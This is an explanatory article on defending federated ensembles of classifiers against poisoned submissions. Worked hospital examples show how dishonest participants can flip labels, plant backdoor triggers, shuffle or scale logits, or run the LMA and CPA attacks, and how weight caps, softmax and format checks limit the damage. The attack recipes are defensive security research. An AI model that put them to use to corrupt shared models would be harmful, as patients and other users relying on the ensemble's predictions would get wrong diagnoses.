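# Defending federated ensembles against poisoned and colluding predictions: weight caps, temperature scaling and confidence thresholds

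## How a federated ensemble combines shared predictions

Federated learning is a method for training a machine-learning model on data held by several organisations or devices, without gathering the data in one place. *Federated Distillation* (Li, Gou and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to a framework that Google introduced in 2017, and describes one round of its classic algorithm, federated averaging, in four steps. A central server sends the current model's parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) to some of the participants. Each participant trains the model further on its private data and sends back the changed parameters. The server averages these into a new shared model for the next round, usually weighting each participant's contribution by the size of its dataset.

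This arrangement requires every participant to run the same model design. Large models also take a lot of bandwidth to send back and forth, and their parameters can reveal information about the data behind them. *FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019) proposed avoiding the shared design by having participants share only their models' outputs on a set of examples that everyone can see. It was motivated partly by medical institutions, which may each need their own model and may not want to show it to anyone. Ten participants, each with a different neural network, gained about 20% in test accuracy on average over what they could reach without collaborating. Li, Gou and colleagues hold that private data is also harder to recover from outputs than from parameters. Outputs can still leak private information, which is the subject of *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*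 (2025).

An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions are combined. In a federated ensemble, the models have different owners, called participants (or "clients" in many papers), who share only predictions. The server collects and combines these predictions. A submission is whatever one participant sends for one example.

### One round, step by step

1. The server chooses the examples. They may be a single query from a user or a batch from a public dataset, meaning unlabelled examples that all participants can see. Li and Wang drew 5,000 at random for each round.
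2. Each participant runs its own model on every example.
3. Each participant sends its submissions to the server.
4. For each example, the server combines the submissions into one prediction.
5. The server uses the combined prediction, either as an answer or as training material.

When the combined prediction is itself the answer, the process is called federated inference. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any scheme in which a server queries participants' models and merges the results. *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the query, the models and the individual predictions must all stay hidden and only the final output may be revealed. Under that definition, the server could not inspect a suspicious prediction, so any check would have to run inside the encrypted computation.

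Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In federated distillation, the teacher is the ensemble, and the student learns from its combined predictions. Which model is the student depends on the design. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) studies a version in which the server trains its own model on the combined predictions. In *Who to Trust?* (Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues, 2025), the server returns the combined predictions to the participants, who use them to refine their own models.

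Federated inference and distillation pose different problems for a defender. In inference, a false submission can spoil an answer immediately. Dhasade and colleagues allow the dishonest participants to change from one query to the next, which makes a record of past behaviour useless. In distillation, a false submission becomes part of a training target, and the student may retain what it learned from it long after the round ends, but the damage occurs only through training on many examples. Roux and colleagues also assume that participants keep the same identity throughout, so the server can compare each one's submissions over time.

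### Labels, probabilities and logits

Suppose five hospitals each have a model for the same disease, and a patient has that disease. Four honest hospitals submit 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.62 as the probability that the patient has it, and a dishonest fifth submits 0.01. The server reports "disease" if the combined probability is above 0.5.

A hospital could send its prediction in any of three forms. A label is the name of the most likely class. A probability vector has one non-negative number per class, and the numbers sum to 1. Logits are the model's raw class scores, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the two logits, which is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a disease probability *p*.

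If every hospital counts equally, the same five opinions lead to different results:

| Form of submission | Four honest hospitals | Dishonest hospital | Combined result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | disease, four times | no disease | 4 votes to 1 | correct |
| Probability | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.516 | correct |
| Logit gap | 0.85, 0.62, 0.41, 0.49 | −4.60 | −0.45, which softmax turns into 0.39 | wrong |

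Labels do best here, but they discard each hospital's confidence. Hospitals that predict 0.51 and 0.99 cast the same vote, so the server cannot tell a close case from a clear one or soften an overconfident prediction. Probabilities keep that information and still limit every submission to between 0 and 1. The worst the fifth hospital could do to this patient is submit 0 instead of 0.01, which would hardly change the average.

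Logits have no such floor. A probability of 0.01 already corresponds to a gap of −4.60, several times the size of any honest hospital's, and the fifth hospital could send −100. Li and Wang shared logits and expected little difference from sharing softmax scores. That may well be right when all participants are honest, but the table shows that it fails when one hospital in five is dishonest, even if its attack is fairly restrained. Dhasade and colleagues similarly criticise COPUR, an earlier defence that works on logits, for being highly sensitive to their magnitude.

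A server that receives logits can restore the limit by applying softmax to each submission before averaging. It should also check that any vector submitted as probabilities has nonnegative entries that sum to 1, because without this check the server would average in invalid values such as −3.

### The weighted average and one participant's influence

Equal counting is a special case of the weighted average. Let *p*ᵢ be participant *i*'s probability for some class and *w*ᵢ its aggregation weight, the share it has in the result. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The combined probability is

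P = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

and the server does the same sum for every class. Now suppose that one participant is dishonest, with weight *w* and submission *q*. The honest participants share the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. Write *h* for their own weighted mean, that is, what the server would have got without the dishonest one. Then

P = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wq* = *h* + *w*(*q* − *h*)

so the dishonest participant moves the result away from the honest mean by its weight times the distance between its submission and that mean. Roux and colleagues split the average in the same way for a whole group of dishonest participants, with *w* as the group's joint share and *q* as its mean submission.

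For the five hospitals, the honest mean *h* is 0.6425 and the fifth hospital's weight *w* is 0.2. The fifth hospital's prediction of 0.01 is 0.6325 below *h*, so it lowers the result by 0.2 × 0.6325 = 0.1265, from 0.6425 to 0.516. The answer doesn't change, because the result is still 0.016 above 0.5.

Because *q* and *h* both lie between 0 and 1, the shift in any class's probability cannot exceed *w*. A participant trying to deny the disease can lower its combined probability the most by sending *q* = 0, which leaves (1 − *w*)*h*. At a weight of 0.2, this stays above 0.5 only if the honest mean is above 0.625. Our patient's honest mean is 0.6425, just high enough to keep the diagnosis. For a patient with an honest mean of 0.60, one hospital in five could change the diagnosis by lowering the combined probability to 0.48.

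Parameters, like logits, lack this protection. Roux and colleagues point out that a single dishonest participant in federated averaging can work out the sum of the others' parameters and send whatever brings the average to a value of its choice. They compared federated averaging with prediction sharing using 20 participants on CINIC-10, a set of small labelled images. Federated averaging collapsed when 10% of the participants sent random noise in place of parameters. Prediction sharing lost only a little accuracy when 45% were dishonest and all returned the same random label for each image. Both attacks were deliberately naive, and the same researchers went on to build far more damaging ones. The bound on predictions is therefore an advantage, but it only limits how far a dishonest participant can shift the average, and does not stop it from targeting inputs on which honest participants are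 closely divided.

### Where the weights come from

The formula makes *w* a large part of the security question, and most weighting schemes had accuracy in view rather than dishonesty.

The simplest choice is an equal share, 1/*n* for each of *n* participants. Li and Wang used it almost everywhere, and in one experiment turned down two weaker models slightly. Kovalchuk and colleagues show what equal shares buy. They bound the mean squared error of the combined prediction by

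*B*² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)*S*)

where *B* bounds the bias of the weighted combination, σ² the variance of individual errors, ρ the correlation between them, and *S* is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the examples. *S* is smallest, at 1/*n*, when all the weights are equal, so no other weighting cancels more independent noise. The bias is another matter. A hospital that has never seen a disease counts as much on that disease as a hospital that treats it every day.

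Giving every participant's predictions equal weight can greatly reduce accuracy when data are non-IID, meaning distributed differently across participants. In *Revisiting Ensembling in One-Shot Federated Learning*, Allouah, Dhasade and colleagues (2024) divided CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, very unevenly among 20 participants. An ensemble with equal weights classified 15.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When the participants instead trained a small neural network to combine the predictions, accuracy was 44.2%. With a milder imbalance, the figures were 48.4% and 75.6%.

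The other traditional choice is to weight participants by dataset size. *Towards One-shot Federated Learning* (Amato, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents this alongside equal weighting: a participant with *n*ᵢ training examples gets a weight of *n*ᵢ divided by everyone's total. *FedVG* (2026) notes that size may not track model quality when participants' data differ. A dishonest participant can also claim any number of examples, because only it can count its private records.

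Reported validation accuracy, the share of held-out examples that a participant says its model classifies correctly, has the same defect. Dhasade and colleagues describe an earlier method, FedMDR, that requires participants to report their accuracy on a public dataset and weights their predictions by it. Honest reports would be useful, but a dishonest participant can report a high accuracy to get a large weight.

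It is better for the server to do the scoring. *Enhancing One-Shot Federated Learning Through Data and Ensemble Co-Boosting* (2024) reports that, given good validation data, a server can find weights that outperform both equal weights and weights based on dataset size. The server needs labelled examples for this, which a public dataset often lacks. It also has to make the test examples hard to distinguish from the others, because a participant that recognises them can answer them honestly and lie about the rest.

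Some schemes set new weights for each example, so that a hospital has more influence on cases like those in its own data. In the method of Kovalchuk and colleagues, the server uses a statistical description of each participant's data to estimate how familiar an example should be to that participant, and sets the weights accordingly. The participants supply these descriptions, so a participant could gain influence by submitting a false one, just as it could by reporting a false dataset size.

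Weights that depend on the submission itself worry me, and the hospital example shows why. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes, and it is low when a model is nearly certain. *FedCDC* (Shi, Ohl and Faltings, 2025) is one of the papers that use it for weighting. Suppose the server made each hospital's weight proportional to 1 divided by the entropy of its prediction, on the theory that certainty reflects knowledge. The dishonest hospital is the most certain of the five, so it would get about 74% of the total weight, and the combined probability would fall to 0.17.

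### Three safeguards

Each of the basic safeguards works on a different part of the calculation. A weight cap limits any one participant's aggregation weight, and therefore limits *w*. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number *T* before softmax. When *T* is above 1, this makes extreme probabilities less extreme, including those from honest participants. A confidence threshold determines whether a prediction is accepted, rejected or withheld, based on its largest probability, so a result as close as 0.516 could go to a doctor for review instead of being issued as a diagnosis.

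## Deciding which attacks to defend against

A check that catches extreme values may miss false values within the normal range, and a limit that contains the damage from one dishonest hospital may fail against three. The server operator therefore has to decide early what kind of attacker to prepare for. A threat model records this decision by specifying what the attacker wants, how many participants it controls and what it can see.

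### Writing a threat model

An untargeted attacker wants to cause as many wrong predictions as possible. Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024) assume this aim in *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*. A targeted attacker wants to cause errors on particular inputs or a single class, such as a disease it wants the ensemble to miss. An attacker may also leave the predicted answers unchanged but make their confidence scores unreliable.

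Overall accuracy is a good measure of general damage, but it can miss attacks on a rare class or on confidence. If 2% of patients have a disease, an attack that hides every case lowers accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. An attack on confidence may not lower it at all. In the previous section's example, four honest hospitals gave a patient's diagnosis a mean probability of 0.6425. If the fifth hospital submits 0.30, the combined probability is 0.574. The diagnosis doesn't change, but a server that refers every result below 0.60 to a doctor would now refer this one. If the fifth hospital submits 1, the combined probability rises to 0.714, and the diagnosis looks more certain than it is.

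Most papers express dishonest participants as a share of the total and keep that share below half. Yu and colleagues explain that tampering becomes straightforward above 50%. Roux and colleagues use 9 dishonest participants out of 20 in their main tests, just below that limit. Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2024), in *HYDRA-FL*, use 20% and concede that even this is unreasonable in practical systems. That may be true of a phone keyboard with millions of users, but in an ensemble of five hospitals, one dishonest hospital is already 20%.

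The damage attackers can do depends on their combined share of the aggregation weight, so one hospital with a weight of 0.4 can do as much damage as two with 0.2 each. One person can also control several participants. Roux and colleagues give the example of the artist Simon Weckert, who walked around Berlin with 99 smartphones and made Google Maps show a traffic jam that did not exist.

The papers differ most in what they assume the attacker can see. Roux and colleagues let dishonest participants read every honest submission before sending their own. Khan and colleagues give the attacker the honest participants' data, to test their method against a very strong opponent. Yu and colleagues assume the attacker knows the public dataset, the combining rule and whatever is on the devices it controls, but nothing about the honest participants.

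An operator might hope to keep honest submissions secret by encrypting them on their way to the server. In distillation, however, the server often returns the combined predictions, and a participant that knows its own weight can undo the average. Rearranging the formula for the combined probability gives

*h* = (P − *wq*)/(1 − *w*)

The fifth hospital, which submitted 0.01 and got back 0.516, can calculate the honest mean exactly, as (0.516 − 0.002)/0.8 = 0.6425. This comes too late for the current round, but it helps in later rounds if the same examples return. A participant with a decent model can also guess that the others will predict roughly what it does. It is safer to assume that the attacker knows both the honest mean and the combining rule.

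For the five hospitals, a first threat model could read:

- Aim: to make the ensemble miss one disease, or to keep doubtful cases away from a doctor.
- Control: one hospital, with a weight of 0.2.
- Sight: the public dataset, the combining rule and the combined predictions from earlier rounds.
- Left out: two or more hospitals working together, and anyone who breaks into the server.

The last line is easy to forget. Doctors who rely on the diagnoses need to know what nobody has tried to prevent.

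### Flipping labels

In the simplest attack, a dishonest participant replaces correct labels in its training data with wrong ones, trains as usual and shares the resulting model's predictions. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) calls this dirty-label poisoning. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), for example, dishonest participants relabelled all their training images of circles as donuts, left the images unchanged and followed the protocol. The ten participants in that experiment shared parameters, but an attacker could relabel its data in the same way before sharing predictions.

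The submissions are the real output of a trained model, so they can't be detected from their format. A hospital that had accidentally miscoded its records would send similar predictions, which is one reason the term "Byzantine" covers faults as well as malice.

*Federated Art Chase* also tests a backdoor, an attack that makes a model misbehave only when an input contains a certain pattern. Each dishonest participant took 20% of its training images, all from classes other than donut, turned a fixed 32-pixel pattern in the corner white and relabelled the images as donuts. In a federated ensemble, a participant with such a model would predict normally on ordinary public examples, so it would pass any test based on them. A student trained on those examples has little opportunity to learn the pattern. Federated inference is more exposed because anyone who can send a query can include the pattern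 in it. The participant's weight still limits the damage.

Flipping labels in the submission takes less work than corrupting a model. The participant changes the answer just before sending it, so it doesn't even need to have a model. It can also falsify its answers for only some patients.

This attack can be weak in distillation. In the random-label test from the previous section, it lowered the accuracy of the server's model only from 80.2% to 76.9%, probably because random labels have no pattern for the model to learn. The dishonest participants held 45% of the weight, but over many similar images they spread it evenly across ten classes. This adds about 0.045 to each class, so the correct one usually stays ahead.

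A single query gets no such averaging, so the random class receives the full 0.45. The correct class then wins only if its honest mean exceeds that of the random class by more than 0.45/0.55 = 0.82. The 76.9% should therefore not reassure someone running federated inference.

### Shifting probability

An attacker can make smaller changes to a probability vector than to a label. In probability shifting, the attacker moves some of the submitted probability towards a chosen class or changes the confidence, with or without changing the top class.

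Suppose a patient has a faint chest scan, and the honest hospitals' predictions average 0.50 for viral pneumonia, 0.30 for clear lungs and 0.20 for bacterial pneumonia. The fifth hospital's model gives the same probabilities, but the hospital moves 0.15 from viral pneumonia to clear lungs and submits 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. If the hospital has a weight of 0.2, this narrows viral pneumonia's lead over clear lungs in the ensemble from 0.20 to 0.14. A hospital with weight *w* that moves an amount *d* from one class to another changes the gap between them by 2*wd*.

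The answer is still viral pneumonia, and the false submission looks like an honest disagreement. But a patient whose correct diagnosis led by only 0.05 would have received the wrong one. An attacker who only wants to change close cases can therefore avoid extreme values. Roux and colleagues also disguise stronger attacks as honest predictions, which matters once the server filters submissions. The Temperature Scaling Attack, discussed again under temperature scaling, targets confidence rather than accuracy.

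### Shuffling and scaling

A dishonest participant can also submit its real confidence values but attach them to the wrong classes. *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack of this kind called FDLA. The participant gives its top class the lowest value and gives every other class the value of the class ranked above it. If its model assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog, 0.07 for deer and 0.03 for ship, it submits 0.70 for dog, 0.20 for deer, 0.07 for ship and 0.03 for cat. The submission still sums to 1 and is exactly as confident as the honest one, so neither a format check nor a limit on confidence would catch it.

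The reported damage is harder to interpret. With 50 participants, 30% of them dishonest, FDLA lowered average accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, from 78.7% to 58.2% in a basic form of federated distillation. Submitting only zeros lowered it slightly more, to 55.4%. The average also seems to have included the attackers' own models. If those had fallen to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, while every honest model stayed at 78.7%, the average would have been 0.7 × 78.7 + 0.3 × 10 = 58.1%. This is almost exactly the reported figure, so the result is weak evidence that FDLA harmed the honest participants' models.

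A follow-up study largely confirms the suspicion. In *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported the honest participants' accuracy separately. It rose from 66.5% without an attack to 68.5% when 30% of participants used FDLA on SVHN, and it also rose slightly on CIFAR-10.

Yu and colleagues design the shuffle more carefully. They argue that logits carry information about both which class is most likely and how similar the classes are to one another, and that a good attack should destroy both. Reversing the signs leaves the similarities intact. If the logits are 0.9, 0.8, −0.9 and −0.8, reversal gives the first two classes the lowest scores instead of the highest, but their scores are still close to each other, and so are those of the last two.

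Their attack has several steps:

1. The attacker trains a classifier on the public dataset, for which it has labels.
2. For each class, it averages the classifier's logits over examples of that class.
3. It sorts the averaged logits into a high, a middle and a low group.
4. It makes 500 random attempts to swap values between the groups, keeping only the swaps that mix the groups more thoroughly.
5. It makes sure that the largest logit has moved to the smallest one's position, and stores the result as the shuffle for that class.
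6. During the attack, it applies these shuffles to its own logits and multiplies them by a factor greater than 1.

The effect of the multiplication depends on what the server averages. Suppose a hospital's logits are 2 for viral pneumonia, 1 for clear lungs and −1 for bacterial pneumonia, and a shuffle changes them to 1, −1 and 2. Multiplying by 3 gives 3, −3 and 6. If the server averages raw logits, this triples the hospital's contribution to the average. If the server applies softmax to each submission first, the false probability of bacterial pneumonia rises only from 0.71 to 0.95, and no factor can take it above 1.

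Yu and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, with three forms of federated distillation. When 30% of participants were dishonest, it did more damage in all three than flipping labels in the training data. It also did more damage than adding a large vector to the logits, although they limited that vector to the same range of values as their own attack.

FedDF was the most resistant of the three, which they attribute to its use of softmax and to distillation on the server. Softmax alone is a doubtful explanation because FedDF, as they describe it, applies softmax after averaging the logits, when one participant's huge values have already affected the average. DS-FL also applies softmax after averaging, and the attack succeeded against it at 30%. FedDF also differs in that its participants send parameters and the server calculates the logits. The result therefore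 doesn't justify delaying softmax until after averaging.

The follow-up to FDLA introduces a blunter attack, PCFDLA, with a setting for how confident the lie looks. The participant finds its second most likely class, gives it a chosen value *S* and gives every other class −*S*. After softmax, with ten classes, the false class has a probability of

1/(1 + 9*e*^(−2*S*))

which is 0.45 when *S* is 1, 0.86 when *S* is 2 and 0.98 when *S* is 3. The second most likely class is a clever choice, because it needs the least help to overtake the correct one.

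Unlike FDLA, this attack clearly harmed the honest participants. In the basic form of federated distillation, their accuracy on CINIC-10 fell from 53.2% to 48.3% with 10% of participants dishonest, 45.5% with 20% and 32.1% with 30%. On SVHN, accuracy was lowest, at 33.9%, with 20% of participants dishonest rather than 30%, so single results deserve some caution. In a separate test with pictures of cats, "deer" predictions rose from 5,014 to 10,620 out of 50,000.

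Tang and colleagues describe PCFDLA as stealthy because the attackers' models looked similar to the honest ones when plotted. But a server that receives only predictions would never see the models. It would see vectors containing one *S* and a row of −*S*, which are easy to recognise and are not valid probabilities, so the format check from the previous section would reject them. An attacker could pass the check by applying softmax first, but could then no longer send unlimited values.

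### Two attacks built on the honest mean

Roux and colleagues look for the valid probability vector that does the most harm. Both of their attacks use the honest participants' mean prediction for each example and put a probability of 1 on a single false class.

In the loss maximisation attack (LMA), that class is the one the honest participants find least likely. The attack takes its name from the loss, the measure of error that the student minimises during training, which here compares the combined prediction with the honest mean. For squared error the reasoning is short. If *h* is now the whole vector of honest probabilities and *hₖ* the probability of class *k*, the squared distance between *h* and a submission with everything on class *k* is

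(the sum of all squared honest probabilities) + 1 − 2*hₖ*

Only the last term depends on the choice of class, so the distance is greatest when *hₖ* is smallest. Roux and colleagues prove that the same choice is best for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and that no mixture of classes can do better.

The class prior attack (CPA) instead uses the similarity between classes. To measure it, the attacker runs a trained model over the public dataset and calculates the covariance of its probabilities for each pair of classes. Covariance is high when two probabilities tend to rise together and low when one tends to fall as the other rises. For each example, the dishonest participants then choose the class with the lowest covariance with the honest answer. Roux and colleagues acknowledge that giving the attacker a trained model is unrealistic, but they do so to find out how harmful the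 attack could be. The attacker could use the server's model from an earlier round, or knowledge of the subject, in its place.

For the patient with the faint scan, bacterial pneumonia is the least likely class, so under LMA the fifth hospital submits 1 for it. Under CPA, the hospital instead submits 1 for clear lungs, because viral and bacterial pneumonia look similar in general and clear lungs resemble neither.

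| Submission from the fifth hospital | Viral | Clear lungs | Bacterial | Answer | Distance from honest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest mean) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | viral | 0 |
| LMA: all on bacterial | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 | viral | 0.198 |
| CPA: all on clear lungs | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.16 | clear lungs | 0.177 |

LMA moves the combined prediction further than CPA, as intended, but only CPA changes the answer, sending a sick patient home. CPA succeeds here because its target, clear lungs, was also the second most likely class, which a hospital using PCFDLA would have chosen. With more classes, the two attacks will often choose different targets. For a server that answers single queries, the main threat is an attack that promotes the second most likely class. How far the prediction moves matters more in distillation, where the student learns from the whole vector.

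The distinction disappears when a larger share of the hospitals is dishonest. If two of five hospitals used LMA and the honest mean stayed the same, bacterial pneumonia would reach 0.52 and viral pneumonia would fall to 0.30.

In Roux and colleagues' main tests, 9 of 20 participants were dishonest and the server took a plain average. The figures are the final accuracy of the server's model, in per cent:

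| Dishonest participants send | CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest predictions | 80.2 | 87.7 |
| The same random label | 76.9 | 84.6 |
| LMA | 54.6 | 73.4 |
| CPA | 45.9 | 68.4 |

On CINIC-10, choosing the false class carefully increased the loss from 3 points to 26 or 34. The share of dishonest participants and the form of their submissions were the same in every attack, but the false predictions became consistent. Under CPA, every image that the honest participants call a ship receives the same false class, so a student can learn that class as if it were correct. This may also be why CPA did more damage than LMA, whose false class can vary from one ship to the next.

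The exact figures are less certain than the ranking. Roux and colleagues ran each experiment with two random seeds, and the LMA result on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 8.6 points. They also gave all participants data from the same distribution. Non-IID data would make honest participants disagree more, leaving smaller leads for an attacker to overturn.

### Why shared predictions are still sturdier than shared parameters

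Despite the damage their attacks cause, Roux and colleagues consider prediction sharing more robust than federated averaging. One reason is the bound on false predictions described in the previous section. Another is that dishonest participants influence the server's model only indirectly, by changing what it trains on.

They turn this into a bound on the gradient, the quantity that tells the student how to adjust its parameters at each step. For both squared error and cross-entropy with softmax, the gradient depends linearly on the difference between the student's prediction and its target. Dishonest participants with a joint weight *w* and a mean submission *q* change the target by *w*(*q* − *h*). If *g* is the gradient with them and *gₕ* the gradient from the honest mean alone, then

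‖*g* − *gₕ*‖ ≤ *Cw*‖*q* − *h*‖ ≤ √2 *Cw*

The double bars denote length. *C* depends on the student's parameters and the example, but not on what anyone submits. √2 is the maximum distance between two probability vectors, reached when each has all its probability on a different class.

The error in the gradient thus grows in proportion to the dishonest share. It is at most 0.07*C* when 1 of 20 equally weighted participants is dishonest, and at most 0.64*C* when 9 are. Roux and colleagues show that when training on the false targets converges, the student is close to a point where training on honest targets could have converged. Plain parameter averaging has no comparable guarantee.

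The bound is reassuring for small shares but not very informative for large ones. Nobody knows *C* in advance, and limiting the gradient error does not guarantee a limited loss of accuracy, since the fall to 45.9% occurred while the error was within the bound.

Sharing predictions also gives an attacker fewer options than sharing parameters. An attacker who can send parameters can calculate an update from false predictions and send that, so every attack in this section has a counterpart in federated averaging. Most attacks on parameters, however, have no equivalent among probability vectors. This comparison is with plain federated averaging, so it does not show that a plain average of predictions is safer than a well-defended average of parameters.

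### When distillation amplifies poisoning

*HYDRA-FL* appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that distillation can make poisoning worse, an effect the paper calls attack amplification. The apparent contradiction comes mostly from a difference in who sends what. In *HYDRA-FL*, participants share parameter updates, as in federated averaging, and the server combines these with a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter. Distillation happens on the participants' side, where each participant trains on its own data while also trying to stay close to the shared model it received from the server.

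This normally helps with non-IID data, because it stops the participants' models from drifting apart. But if dishonest participants have poisoned the shared model, models that stay close to it learn the poisoned behavior. Khan and colleagues tested two such methods, including FedNTD, in which participants imitate the shared model's outputs for every class except the correct one. The table compares FedNTD with federated averaging when 20% of participants are dishonest. A lower α means more unevenly distributed data.

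| Dataset | Federated averaging: no attack → attack | FedNTD: no attack → attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.1 → 74.5 | 93.0 → 58.1 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.05 | 44.7 → 31.3 | 46.9 → 21.7 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | 54.7 → 35.7 | 57.0 → 32.6 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.3 | 66.3 → 42.5 | 68.0 → 46.7 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | 70.6 → 48.3 | 71.8 → 52.5 |

FedNTD was always better without an attack. Under attack, it was much worse on MNIST and on the most uneven versions of CIFAR-10, but better on the two more even versions. The other method, MOON, aligns the models' internal representations instead of their outputs. Under attack, it did 0.4 to 5.2 points worse than federated averaging in every setting.

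Khan and colleagues claim that amplification is inherent in any method that aligns participants with the server. They mostly assume this in their formal argument, where they start by stating that the loss rises with the strength of distillation whenever anyone is dishonest, and then take the derivative. The experiments support a narrower claim, that amplification is a serious risk when data are very uneven.

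The remedy, also called HYDRA-FL, weakens the imitation of the shared model's final outputs and adds some imitation at an earlier layer of the network. On MNIST, it raised FedNTD's accuracy under attack from 58.1% to 76.7%. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.05, accuracy rose only from 21.7% to 25.2%, still below federated averaging. HYDRA-FL also changes how participants train, so a server that receives only predictions cannot apply it for them.

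Roux and colleagues ask whether it is safer to send predictions or parameters to the server. Khan and colleagues assume the parameters are poisoned and ask whether honest participants should imitate the result. Both concerns apply to a federated ensemble whose server returns the combined predictions for participants to learn from, as in FedMD. Dishonest participants can add only a limited amount of poison through their submissions, but honest participants then train on it and may pass some of it on in the next round. The losses under PCFDLA occurred in such systems. An operator who returns predictions should therefore include honest participants' models among the things the threat model lists for protection.

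## Capping each participant's weight

In the first threat model, the dishonest hospital among the five had a weight of 0.2, but nothing described so far keeps its weight there. If the server sets weights by dataset size or reported accuracy, that hospital could get a weight of 0.4 or more, and its false predictions would then do proportionally more damage. A weight cap prevents this by limiting any one participant's aggregation weight.

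### Three things called "weight clipping"

Another name for the cap is weight clipping, which is confusing because both words have other meanings in machine learning.

In federated learning, clipping usually means shrinking the parameter updates that participants send. Rahmati and Rahmati (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation*, limit the length of each update to twice the median and scale down any that exceed it. If four updates have lengths of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and a fifth has a length of 50, the limit is 2.2, so the fifth is multiplied by 0.044. A variant called centred clipping limits each update's distance from a reference point. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, consider centred clipping biased and propose a replacement.

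Clipping updates does not limit aggregation weights. Rahmati and Rahmati weight each participant by its reputation, which is at most 1, times its number of training examples. Suppose 20 participants have equal reputations. If 19 of them have 1,000 examples each and the last reports 19,000, the last one gets half the total weight, even if its update is clipped.

In the third meaning, the weights are a neural network's parameters, and clipping forces each one into a fixed range during training, such as −0.01 to 0.01. A server that receives only predictions has no access to updates or parameters, so it can clip only the aggregation weights.

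### The constraint and what it guarantees

Call the cap *c*. The server may use any aggregation weights that satisfy

0 ≤ *w*ᵢ ≤ *c* for every participant, and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ = 1

The participants' weights must sum to 1. If all *n* participants are at the cap *c*, their weights add up to *nc*, so *c* cannot be below 1/*n*. For five hospitals, the lowest possible cap is 0.20.

Because the ensemble takes a weighted average, a participant can move any class's probability away from the honest mean by at most its weight *w*, which the cap limits to *c*. The same limit applies if a participant changes its probability from *q* to *q*′ while everything else stays the same, because the combined probability changes by *w*(*q*′ − *q*). Both limits hold regardless of how much the participant knows about the others.

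This argument needs valid probabilities, so it fails if the server averages raw logits.

It also assumes that a submission has no effect on the weights. *Federated Learning* (2021) points out that a dishonest participant may corrupt both its own contribution and the way the server processes it. If the server calculates weights from the submissions, as in entropy weighting, a cap still limits the dishonest participant's own weight. But a false submission might also shift weight between honest participants, and the cap doesn't limit the effect of that shift.

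### The five hospitals with unequal weights

Suppose the dishonest hospital has a weight of 0.40 and the four honest ones have 0.15 each. The submissions are the same as before, with an honest mean of 0.6425 and a false prediction of 0.01. The table shows the ensemble's prediction for the sick patient under different caps.

| Rule | Dishonest hospital's weight | Each honest hospital's weight | Combined probability | Answer |
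|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.390 | wrong |
| Cap of 0.25, then rescale all weights | 0.294 | 0.176 | 0.456 | wrong |
| Cap of 0.25, excess shared among the others | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.484 | wrong |
| Cap of 0.20, excess shared among the others | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.516 | correct |

A cap of 0.25 reduces the damage but doesn't save the diagnosis. The break-even weight, at which the combined probability is exactly 0.5, follows from setting *h* + *w*(*q* − *h*) equal to 0.5:

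*w* = (*h* − 0.5)/(*h* − *q*) = 0.1425/0.6325 ≈ 0.225

If the dishonest hospital submits 0 instead of 0.01, the break-even weight falls to 0.222. Any cap below 0.222 protects this patient from any single dishonest hospital, provided the predictions of the other, honest hospitals have the same mean.

### Redistributing the excess

The second row of the table shows an easy mistake. The server reduces 0.40 to 0.25, which leaves a total of 0.85, and then divides every weight by 0.85 to bring the total back to 1. This raises the capped weight from 0.25 to 0.294. Repeating both steps gives 0.262 and then 0.253, so the weight approaches the cap but always ends slightly above it.

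The server should instead keep the capped weights fixed and rescale only the others:

1. Divide all the weights by their sum. If none is above *c*, stop.
2. Set every weight above *c* to exactly *c*, and don't change it again.
3. Multiply the remaining weights by a common factor that brings the total back to 1. If *m* weights are at the cap, the factor is (1 − *mc*) divided by the sum of the remaining weights.
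4. If this pushes another weight above *c*, return to step 2.

Suppose the weights are 0.40, 0.24, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.10, and the cap is 0.25. After the first weight drops to 0.25, the other four have to grow from a total of 0.60 to 0.75, which raises the second from 0.24 to 0.30. The server then caps the second weight at 0.25 as well. The last three share the remaining 0.50 and end at 0.194, 0.167 and 0.139.

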